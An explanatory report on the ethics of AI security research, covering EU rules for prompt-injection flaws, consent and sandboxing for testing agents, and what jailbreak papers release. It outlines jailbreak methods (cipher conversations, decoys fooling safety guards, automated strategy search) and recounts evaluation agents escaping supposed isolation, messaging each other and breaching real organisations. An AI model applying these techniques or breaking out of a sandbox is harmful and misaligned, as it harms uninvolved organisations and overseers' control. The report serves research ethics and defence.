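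The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. It also covers remote processing that the product needs to function, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for its design. On a plain reading, an agent that customers download, such as Claude Desktop, is covered. An agent that exists only as a website probably isn't, because the Act mostly leaves stand-alone online services to other laws. Whether the Act covers the invoice assistant could depend on whether the firm installs it or opens it in a browser. If the firm installs it and it relies on another company's model, it is less clear how far the vendor's duties extend to that model.

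The duty to report also depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't count, so neither LayerX's report nor Guan's would have triggered the duty. Since confirmed victims of prompt injection are rare, the Act may produce few reports about it for now.

If criminals did use the calendar attack, Anthropic's threat model might not determine whether the weakness counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the manufacturer planned to defend against it. Anthropic could still argue that the weakness lies in the user's choice of extensions, not in its product. A regulator's decision would probably depend on how much of the combination of extensions it attributes to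 Claude.

From December 2027, manufacturers of covered products will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Many of the 96 vendors without a channel would have to create these if they sell such products in the EU. Manufacturers will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, with a limited exception while users are still installing the update.

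## Testing live systems and deciding how much to publish

A researcher could measure how often companies' AI assistants obey instructions hidden in an invoice by emailing such an invoice to 10,000 firms. The result would fill a large gap in the evidence, but the firms would have trouble distinguishing the study from a real attack. Researchers therefore test on systems where they can't harm anyone else. They consider a similar risk when deciding how much of a working attack to publish, because readers could use it against other people.

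### Accounts, data and consent

To test the invoice assistant, a careful researcher would subscribe as a made-up firm, open a second mailbox to send the stranger's emails, and connect the assistant to a test bank that holds no money. The supplier list would contain only invented names.

Whether the researcher also needs permission depends on who runs the software. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), the custom in cybersecurity is that researchers are expected to get explicit consent before testing anything on another organisation's machines, such as a web service. They usually don't need consent to test software on their own machines, even if the test breaks the licence terms. By this custom, a researcher can attack a downloaded open-weight model without asking anyone, but needs the vendor's permission to attack a hosted invoice assistant.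 A bug bounty or safe harbour may provide that permission.

Researchers can also use dummy data instead of real secrets. Lent and colleagues give the example of a 2022 study in which Parikh and colleagues planted invented private records in a model's training data, then tried to recover them to test whether an attacker could extract private data.

Some studies can't avoid involving strangers. In 2023, Singla and colleagues scanned web traffic to study how the war had affected Ukraine's critical infrastructure. They made sure the scans didn't interrupt anyone's traffic, let users opt out, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publication. Lent and colleagues say researchers should also consider the harm of not doing a study. If nobody tests the invoice assistant, for example, a thief may find the flaw first.

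The usual guide to such decisions is the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Its four principles might apply to the invoice assistant as follows.

| Principle | In a test of the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Respect for persons | No real bookkeeper receives the test invoice without agreeing to take part |
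| Beneficence | The tester keeps possible losses small and weighs them against what firms will learn |
| Justice | The people who bear the risk are also among those who benefit |
| Respect for law and public interest | The tester obeys the law, tells the vendor and explains openly what happened |

Security conferences have turned these principles into rules for papers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares six conferences' 2026 rules. All six could reject a paper over its ethics, and four pointed researchers to the Menlo Report. USENIX asked for the most, requiring researchers to identify who might be affected, weigh the harms, list mitigations or the risks that had none, and explain why they went ahead. Two of the other conferences gave only a sentence or two of guidance. For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics discussion optional.

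### Isolation has to be checked

Agents that attack computers carry an extra risk because they choose their own next steps and may choose the wrong target. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. Of these papers, 49 (91%) describe at least one control that protects the lab or the target, such as a sandbox or a person who approves commands, but only 18 (33%) describe two independent controls.

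The 91% is also a generous count because it includes papers whose only control is a prompt instruction limiting which machines the agent may attack, and an agent can ignore that instruction. A paper may describe a sandbox that nobody tested.

Happe and Cito identified nine papers that might have needed an ethics review but don't mention one. In four of these, the agent used the public internet to reach a practice system built to be attacked. An agent with an internet connection can also reach machines whose owners never agreed to a test. Happe and Cito recommend consulting an ethics board in every such case.

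In 2026, tests at two of the largest AI companies reached real organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The earliest evaluation took place in April, at least three months before the public disclosure.

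In the other case, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

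The usual embargo on disclosing a flaw does not suit organisations harmed by a test. A vendor may need 90 days to repair a product, but an organisation that an agent has broken into needs to change its passwords and look for damage the same day. The tester can warn it only if somebody is monitoring what the agent sends out of the sandbox.

Large tests make even a rare failure likely. If isolation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,200 runs is

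1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

A wrong sandbox setting can be worse than a mistake in a single run, because it may affect every run at once. Before the test, testers can check for such errors by trying to contact their own server from inside the sandbox. They can also set an alarm for outgoing traffic and give one person the authority to stop the whole test. These precautions take little work compared with a test that involves a thousand agents.

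### Five things to publish or withhold

After the test, researchers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| What they share | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Other vendors know what to look for | Skilled attackers may be able to rebuild the attack |
| The measurements | Buyers can see which products are weak | So can attackers |
| The attack text | Vendors can reproduce the attack and test their fix | It may work immediately for someone who doesn't understand it |
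| The code | Others can test new models and defences | It can produce fresh attacks after a vendor blocks the old ones |
| Any of these, on request | Genuine researchers can check the claim | Someone posing as a researcher can get it too |

Access on request requires somebody to decide which requesters are genuine. An author answering emails alone is poorly placed to detect a false claim like the one the GTG-1002 operators made. Happe and Cito also question whether restricted access is fair, since it gives some people capabilities that others can't have.

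### The case for release

Replication matters most when a technique is new, because nobody else has confirmed it. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports a jailbreak in which the user and the model communicate in cipher, so the text that reaches the vendor's filters is gibberish. Each success rate comes from five samples, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. Rivasseau withheld the code, so anyone who wants a better estimate has to rebuild the attack from the description. When a technique is well known, other teams have usually shown already that it can work, so they only need to check the newly reported success rate.

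Defenders can also use released attacks to build and test defences. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) describes an attack on guards, small models that check content before an application acts on it. The attack makes a guard judge a harmless decoy instead of the harmful request. Kanwat released the code and the benchmark with a retrained version of one guard. Retraining cut the attack success rate on that guard from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, measured on kinds of attack left out of the training.

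That is much better than releasing an attack alone, but an automated search that could see the retrained guard's scores still beat it on 47 of 50 items. The benchmark covers five guards, and the release repairs only one. People who run the other four can use the code to measure their exposure, but attackers can already use it against them.

The third argument is that attackers will find the technique anyway. This is nearly always true of a known technique, since they can read about it. Kanwat points out that the attack on guards had already appeared in a blog post, so keeping the paper private would not have kept the idea secret. For a new technique, nobody knows how long attackers would take to rediscover it. Rivasseau found that the cipher attack produced only gibberish on older models, which weren't good enough at using the cipher. That suggests the attack became possible recently and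 that others would soon have found it, but this is only a guess.

Lent and colleagues also argue that withholding the code may slow defenders down more than attackers, because defenders are busy with alerts and repairs while attackers can concentrate on turning a published idea into a tool. They cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

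This argument works best for software that customers can patch themselves. Customers of a hosted agent can't retrain its model, and often they can only switch off a feature or remove a permission. They need to know about the danger quickly, but most have no use for the attack code.

### The case for withholding

One reason to withhold a finished attack is that people who could never have written it may be able to use it. Even when every technique involved is already public, a tool that combines them can reduce the skill an attacker needs.

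Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, built such a tool for jailbreaks. It combines and rewrites attack strategies from published papers until a judge model classifies the target's answer as a success. It reached a 100% success rate on all 36 models tested, but the same judge model was used to guide the search and count the successes, so its mistakes could have inflated the result. The tool runs on one consumer graphics card. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that engineers without special expertise in attacking models can operate it, so criminals without that expertise presumably can too.

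Alotaibi and Ahmed released the tool but withheld the full collection of successful attacks. This gives the public only limited protection, because the code can generate new attacks. In the runs with query records, half of the harmful requests needed no more than 24 queries to the target. Withholding the collection may still help, since most runs began with attacks that had succeeded earlier. Someone without it might need many more queries, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test runs that began without earlier successes.

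The other main reason to withhold is that no fix exists yet. A delay gives vendors time to work on one when the technique is new, but if it has been public for two years, another three months will probably achieve very little.

Even for a new technique, the delay needs an end date. Rivasseau plans to release the code only when mitigations have made it useless. Vendors rarely eliminate a kind of jailbreak completely, so the code may never be released, and the success rates would then remain unverified. A fixed date would avoid this, with an extension if the vendor is about to ship a specific fix.

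### What 134 papers released and whom they told

Happe and Cito recorded what each of the 54 papers on offensive agents says about its code and prompts.

| Release | Papers |
|---|---|
| Source code released | 21 (39%) |
| No full code, but attack prompts printed in the paper | 6 (11%) |
| Withheld, or access restricted, for security reasons | 4 (7%) |
| No statement | 23 (43%) |

Half of the papers included code or prompts that readers could use directly. Happe and Cito regard this mainly as a risk, because anyone can use a published agent against a network without its owner's consent.

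Lent and colleagues did a similar count for 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security published from 2019 to 2024. They found that 36% provided no usable code, sometimes because the link was broken or led to an empty page. They consider this a failing because other researchers must rebuild the attack before they can defend against it.

The two reviews reach opposite conclusions about the same act, but both can be right because the attacks they cover differ in risk. Many of the papers in Lent and colleagues' sample describe attacks on older models such as BERT, a text model from 2018, or on small models the researchers trained themselves. Code for these attacks is unlikely to hurt many people. An agent that breaks into networks is more dangerous, and it improves whenever somebody connects it to a better model. Only two of the 54 papers Happe and Cito reviewed mention that future models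 could make their agents more harmful.

Papers that released code or prompts acknowledge possible misuse more often than the others (70% versus 44%). Across all 54 papers, 31 acknowledge possible misuse, but only 8 report a concrete countermeasure. That number rises to 17 if general advice, such as hardening a system, also counts.

Both reviews found that researchers seldom report telling a vendor what they found. In nine of the papers Happe and Cito sampled, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make the agent work, but none of them reported telling the model's developer about the bypass. In three other papers, researchers did tell developers about dangerous capabilities they had observed, and in one, they reported an ordinary software vulnerability to its vendor. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as a routine by-product of the work. They trace the habit to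 the two papers that started the field, one of which they wrote.

None of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues examined reports coordinated disclosure, and 41 don't discuss ethics at all. The lack of reported disclosure is partly understandable, because a model that researchers trained themselves has no vendor, and it isn't obvious whom to warn about a years-old model that thousands of people have downloaded. But some of the papers attacked current commercial models and still don't mention disclosure. Lent and colleagues contrast these with *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), whose researchers told OpenAI and published after it had responded.

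Both reviews could count only what papers state. Some teams may have notified vendors without reporting it, so the true notification rates could be somewhat higher. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting vendors 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper.

### Three ethics statements

In recent papers on attacks against commercial models, researchers differ in how they test live systems and how much they publish. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an attacker model to hold conversations of up to ten rounds with three leading models, and got a harmful answer in 4 of 15 conversations. The table compares its choices with those of two other papers.

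| Work | Vendors told in advance | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | None | Evaluation code, scores and a fine-tuned attacker model | Attack prompts, available to researchers on request |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | None | The tool, its strategies and starting prompts | The full collection of successful attacks, available to affected vendors on request |
| Rivasseau | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | A description of the method | The code |

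Owiredu-Ashley told no vendor because the attacks used familiar framings, such as presenting a request as academic research, and revealed no new technical vulnerability. That is a good reason not to delay publication, but a weaker one for not emailing the vendors. They knew such framings existed but may not have known that these ones would work on their current models, and three of the four successes came in the first message.

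The choice of what to withhold is also a little odd. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, but the list of released items includes an attacker model trained to write such prompts without refusing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed say they notified nobody before submitting their paper because the harmful requests come from public benchmarks that vendors already test against, the attack strategies come from published papers, and the full collection of attacks remains private.

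The first reason shows only that vendors know which requests their models should refuse, and they still don't know which wording gets past the refusal. The second conflicts with the paper's claim elsewhere that the tool often discovers new combinations of strategies that weren't in its starting library. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they will in future notify vendors before submission if their results include previously unreported attack structures. By their own description, these results may already meet that condition.

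The third reason protects the public to the extent that the code can't easily regenerate the attacks. It doesn't help a vendor who hasn't heard of the paper. Alotaibi and Ahmed offer each affected vendor the attacks that worked on its models, along with the dates and model versions, which is what a vendor would need. They could have made vendors the same offer before publication.

Rivasseau reported the attack to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but got no meaningful reply. Rivasseau then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on papers, and one promised to pass the details to the right teams. OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its form on 20 May, asked for more information and forwarded the findings internally. Google didn't answer two reports sent the same day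 through Gemini's feedback function.

The way the attacks were reported was probably part of the problem. Chatbot feedback buttons aren't designed for security research, and Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty. Rivasseau found no way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic except the feedback button, although Anthropic has a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks. Someone outside the industry can easily miss such a programme or be unsure whether an attack qualifies.

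The reports may still have had some effect. Rivasseau had told Anthropic that the easiest defence was to stop users from switching off the model's reasoning. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which returns an error when a user tries to do that. Rivasseau hopes the report played a part but acknowledges a wider trend in the same direction, so the timing is weak evidence that it did. By 5 June, Gemini was also giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers, and Google hasn't told Rivasseau why.

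Researchers should decide separately whether to notify a vendor and whether to delay publication. Notifying a vendor takes an hour or two and is worthwhile for almost any successful attack on a current product, whether or not the technique is new. Delay keeps the results from everyone who could have used them, and it makes most sense when the technique is new and the vendor can do something about it before publication. Owiredu-Ashley, and Alotaibi and Ahmed, could have sent their results to the vendors and published the next day.

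### LLMail-Inject and the release of attack text

The public collection from LLMail-Inject, with its 208,095 attack texts, goes much further than these papers.

The case for publishing the attack texts is strong. The general technique was already well known, and the competition's assistant had no real customers. The four scenarios are narrow, so a thief would have to adapt most of the texts before using them on a firm's invoice assistant. Defenders can use the collection to train a filter or to check whether a new version of a product has become more vulnerable, and other researchers can use it to check the organisers' results. The case would be weaker for a collection of 208,095 working attacks on a bank's current payment agent, even if they all used a familiar technique.

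Publication also makes the collection less useful as a test, because developers can train their models on the attacks, deliberately or by accident. Researchers can publish most of the attacks and hold back a random sample, say 5,000, to test later models. If a model blocks 99% of the public attacks but only 80% of the held-back ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones.
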